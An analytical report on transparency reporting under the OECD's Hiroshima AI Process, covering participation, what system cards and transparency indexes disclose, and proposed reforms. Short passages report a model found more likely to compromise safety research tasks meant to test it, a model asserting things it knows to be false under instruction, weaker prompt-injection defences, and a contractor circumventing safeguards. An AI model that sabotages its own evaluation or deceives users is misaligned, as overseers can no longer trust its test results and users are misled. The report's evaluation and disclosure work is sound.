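The OECD published 25 HAIP reports in 2025. It received 31 under version 2.0 between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and published them together on 2 October. Four more followed in November, bringing the OECD's list of version 2.0 reports to 35.

The reporting organisations vary widely. In 2025 they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in Korea. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on 18 April. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten of the 35 reports from 2026 come from French organisations, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris probably explain much of the increase.

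For Principle 3, the number of reports matters less than whether the developers of the most advanced systems take part. A transport company's report may interest its passengers and suppliers, but it can't make up for a missing report from a company whose models thousands of other businesses use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again in 2026, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, reported for the first time.

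According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 57 organisations had pledged to complete version 2.0 when it was launched. Six months later, only about 20 of them were on the list of submitted reports. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those missing. Mistral's absence is the most conspicuous, since it is France's best-known developer of large models and has never published a HAIP report. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported even though they were not on the OECD's published list of pledges.

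These organisations may simply be late. The OECD had encouraged them to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but in November it announced that it would consider reports submitted up to 15 January 2027. Amazon last reported on 31 October 2025 and SoftBank on 16 April 2025. Both have therefore gone more than twelve months without a new report, which is a ground for delisting under the FAQ. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it said more gently that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually".

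Tick-boxes let the OECD count practices as well as reports. It published its first detailed results, which concern agents, in *Governing agentic AI* on 1 December 2026. Of the 31 organisations that reported by September, 26 build or deploy agents, in fields such as customer service, legal research and healthcare. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents when managing risks over a system's lifetime. These figures come from the organisations' own accounts, so they are better evidence of what companies consider worth reporting than of how well they control their agents.

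Only eight of the 26 organisations describe risk assessments that cover the tools, data, memory and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model itself. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees and examines what each AI tool could do "without human action", so this approach doesn't require a large safety team. These broader assessments matter for Principle 3 because an agent's capabilities depend heavily on what it can access. The same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than in a chat window, and its developer can't list every such combination in a system card. Deployers often know more about these combinations, which is a good reason for the OECD to put question 15, on public reports about capabilities and limitations, to them as well as to developers.

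## Whether the published information is meaningful

The G7 never defined "meaningful information", so a reader who wants to judge a system card or a HAIP report needs a working definition. Under Principle 3, the information should enable people to interpret a system's output and use the system appropriately, and this is the most important part of the definition. Research on AI documentation adds further criteria. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, builds on the requests of the G7 and the White House and proposes that developers regularly publish reports with standard contents. The idea came from social media companies, which began publishing transparency reports after outsiders documented the harm their platforms did. Those reports had shortcomings, so Bommasani and colleagues wanted AI developers to gather the information in one place, follow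 a structure chosen by someone independent, and explain the methods behind their figures.

Together these sources suggest five tests:

- a deployer or user can act on the information;
- it is specific;
- readers can compare it with what other developers publish;
- an outsider can check it;
- it is current.

### Weak and stronger disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, an annual study of what large AI developers disclose, includes two statements from Amazon that differ in how much they help customers act. In 2024, Amazon explained that a new version of its Titan models might perform differently on a customer's tasks, and promised to notify customers and give them time to switch. A customer who read this knew to test each new version before relying on it. A year later, Amazon wrote that it doesn't publicly disclose its versioning protocols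 for the newer Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its lifecycle.

Wan and colleagues give "text generation" as an example of a capability description that is too broad to be useful. Anthropic described a limitation more specifically in its 5.1 card, reporting that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often goes along with standing instructions to assert things it knows to be false. A company that builds a sales assistant on the model can test for this. A numerical score can be less useful. IBM published a score of 0.81 for its Granite model on leaking personal information, where higher is better, but a deployer can't tell from this how often the model would reveal a customer's address.

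Comparison depends on shared measurements. Readers can learn little by comparing Anthropic's score for its simulated vote-suppression campaign with a rival's card unless the rival ran the same simulation. The bias results in Anthropic's card are easier to compare because other developers can use the same questions. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, so readers may have only one company's score even on a standard test.

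Outsiders can check a result most easily when the developer publishes the code and prompts behind it, as IBM did for its risk tests. They can't check it if it depends on a version of the model they can't access. Safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 through its index, the system passed about 8% of the tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The firm was therefore partly measuring a different model. Testers without special access couldn't evaluate Mythos 5 at all.

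Anthropic's 2025 HAIP report links to web pages that can change, which is a weak way to keep disclosures up to date. A change log is much better. For example, after Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards, it rewrote the description in the system card, listed the edits, and kept some of the text about the earlier version, marked as out of date.

### What large developers disclose

For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies for reports and received seven. For six other companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, they compiled the information themselves with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond,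 which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but this comparison exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same, several became stricter, and the set of companies changed. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those that left this to the researchers, and fewer companies wrote one in 2025.

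Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including OpenAI (from 49 to 35) and Meta (from 60 to 31). In 2024 Meta could cite a list of behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, such as giving unqualified medical or legal advice, but Wan and colleagues found no similar disclosure for Llama 4.

The companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' impact. Principle 3 doesn't cover training data or computing power, so a company's total score is a poor measure of how well it follows the principle, and its scores on individual indicators are more useful.

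| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
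| Overlap between its training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between capabilities and risks to incentives, because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. A general usage policy like Anthropic's is enough to earn the point for permitted and prohibited uses, so the perfect result there is less impressive than it looks. The 2025 edition also merged limitations into the wider category of risks, so no indicator now measures the disclosure of limitations separately.

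### How developers present bad results

A company can earn a point in the Index for a result that few readers will notice. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, paid more attention to how results are presented. They compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models. Simula published a summary as *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

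They concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing framework or large computing budgets, and others on settings unavailable through the public API. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

Simula's criticism of the card's emphasis is more serious. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into a model's input, and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A deployer who read only the headline could therefore get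 the wrong impression. The deployer would also need the underlying rates, since seven times a very low rate may still be low.

Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training), although Anthropic had stopped publishing some of the details.

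The reviewers also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This is a problem for Principle 3 even if the card mentions the safeguard, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or Anthropic has restricted it. Judging by the change log, Anthropic has apparently fixed this by sending requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model, in line with Fable 5's other safeguards.

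Developers write cards before a model has many users, so they also need to publish what they learn later. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (April 2026) assessed how well 13 providers do this. The non-profit's researchers read more than 150 documents and looked at four practices: sharing usage data, supporting research on societal impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the providers, which include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

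The leading providers had made significant progress on usage data and moderate progress in other areas. Most other providers lagged, especially on incidents. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Partnership on AI warns that providers increasingly share information in private. For Principle 3, this means a deployer can learn how a model performed in tests before release, but often not how it has failed since.

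### What readers can learn from HAIP reports

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 HAIP reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses and interviews. It found most answers in the reports high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave numbers such as error rates, and most didn't clearly separate current practices from plans.

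The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some of the large model developers, which face the most scrutiny and have the resources to answer in detail, gave less detailed answers than smaller organisations. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" with no request to explain how.

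The survey is weaker evidence than the review of the reports. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of them knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness among AI users in general is probably much lower. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all submitted HAIP reports, donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon Web Services.

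Version 2.0 has more structured questions, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unmitigated?* that it still has a basic gap. The OECD doesn't ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which measures address each risk. An organisation could therefore describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

Their own data suggest that this gap matters. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none. Seventy-one of the 100 reported some protective measure, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly listed when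 the researchers drew it, and both publish much more about misalignment than most companies. The figures are therefore little help in judging the best system cards, but they show what companies tend to leave out when they aren't asked for it.

Much of the reporting under Principle 3 doesn't link limitations to uses in the same way. A statement that a particular limitation makes a particular use unwise is more useful than a list of limitations or a list of prohibited uses. The 2018 model card for the smile detector connected the two in about a page.

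### The case against fuller disclosure

Loose questions may help small and unusual organisations take part, but they don't make the report easier to write, and they don't justify vague answers from the largest developers. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 companies to report. Some valued the vague definition of "advanced AI systems" because it left room for small language models and agents. But many also found the purpose of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give. Bogen and colleagues heard that this uncertainty may put companies off, because they have to spend time deciding what to include. Only six of the 24 organisations in their study had fewer than 250 employees.

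Secrecy is a stronger objection. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures on computing power, together with other technical details, could reveal trade secrets and help bad actors reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. These concerns are reasonable, but most of Google's apply to matters outside Principle 3, such as model architecture and costs. It is much harder to see why a company would need to hide that its model handles long conversations about self-harm badly.

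Red-teaming is the difficult case because a full account of a successful attack is also a set of instructions for repeating it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can acknowledge a security risk without describing its defences, and that US public companies must already describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's account of how a contractor got around Fable 5.1's safeguards is a workable compromise, because deployers can learn from the method without seeing the exact requests. When the details aren't safe to publish, a developer can give a trusted tester private access and publish the tester's conclusions.

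Reporting can also benefit the organisation that does it. Many of Ema and colleagues' interviewees said that preparing the report made departments coordinate and agree on who was responsible for what. This is a good reason to take part, but it isn't evidence that the published report helps anyone else. Most of the interviewees had written the reports, so they were well placed to see the internal benefits and had some reason to stress them.

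The sharpest disagreement is about whether to rank HAIP reports. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a set of slides by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, says that many companies oppose ranking reports without considering differences between business models. The Transparency Index gives this argument some support. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for more information.

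Scoring may also discourage participation. Fourteen companies wrote reports for the Index in 2024 and seven did in 2025, although the companies that declined gave other reasons, such as a lack of time. But readers can compare answers to the same question without adding them up to rank the companies. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know how each one performs on medical questions, which an overall transparency score doesn't measure.

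### Proposed remedies

Bogen and colleagues recommend minimum expectations for answers, examples of good reporting, and a simpler "HAIP-lite" for organisations that would struggle with the full questionnaire. For Principle 3, the minimum could be short: each significant limitation, the evidence for it, the uses it rules out, and the date it was last checked. Some evidence suggests that a template would work. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and the companies' disclosures became more standardised. IBM copied the format of nearly every sample and got the highest score. The danger is that companies learn to write whatever scores well.

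Saeri and colleagues suggest three layers of reporting: a few risks that every large company reports on, further risks for particular sectors, and others that depend on whether the company develops or deploys AI. They draw on climate reporting, where British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made disclosure compulsory. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because there is no unit for measuring a model's limitations as there is for emissions, which companies can measure in tonnes.

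An answer can include the required minimum contents and still be false. Bogen and colleagues therefore want organisations to state which parts of their reports have been independently audited, by whom, when, and what the auditors found. This would take little effort, and the OECD wouldn't have to verify anything. An organisation with no audits could say so, which would help readers decide how far to trust the rest of its report.

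*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluation reports omit important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. It proposes audit cards, which would state who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Readers could then give less weight to a clean result from two days with the public API than to one from two months with the safeguards switched off. But an audit card can't make an auditor independent if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a prototype for outside assurance that examines both how an organisation builds and deploys a system and what results the system produces.

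The *HAIP Handbook* (2025) by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi contains a practical guide and a worksheet, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has published advice on how to answer each question. This guidance should help honest organisations that don't know what to write, but it won't stop a company from misleading its readers. In their slides, Ema and colleagues give that job to government agencies and courts, which can act against deceptive claims, and to journalists, academics and civil society, who can expose them.

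Customers could also put pressure on developers. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers take good HAIP reports into account when they buy AI systems or choose partners. Developers may need this incentive, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the first questionnaire had answered it by the time of the study.
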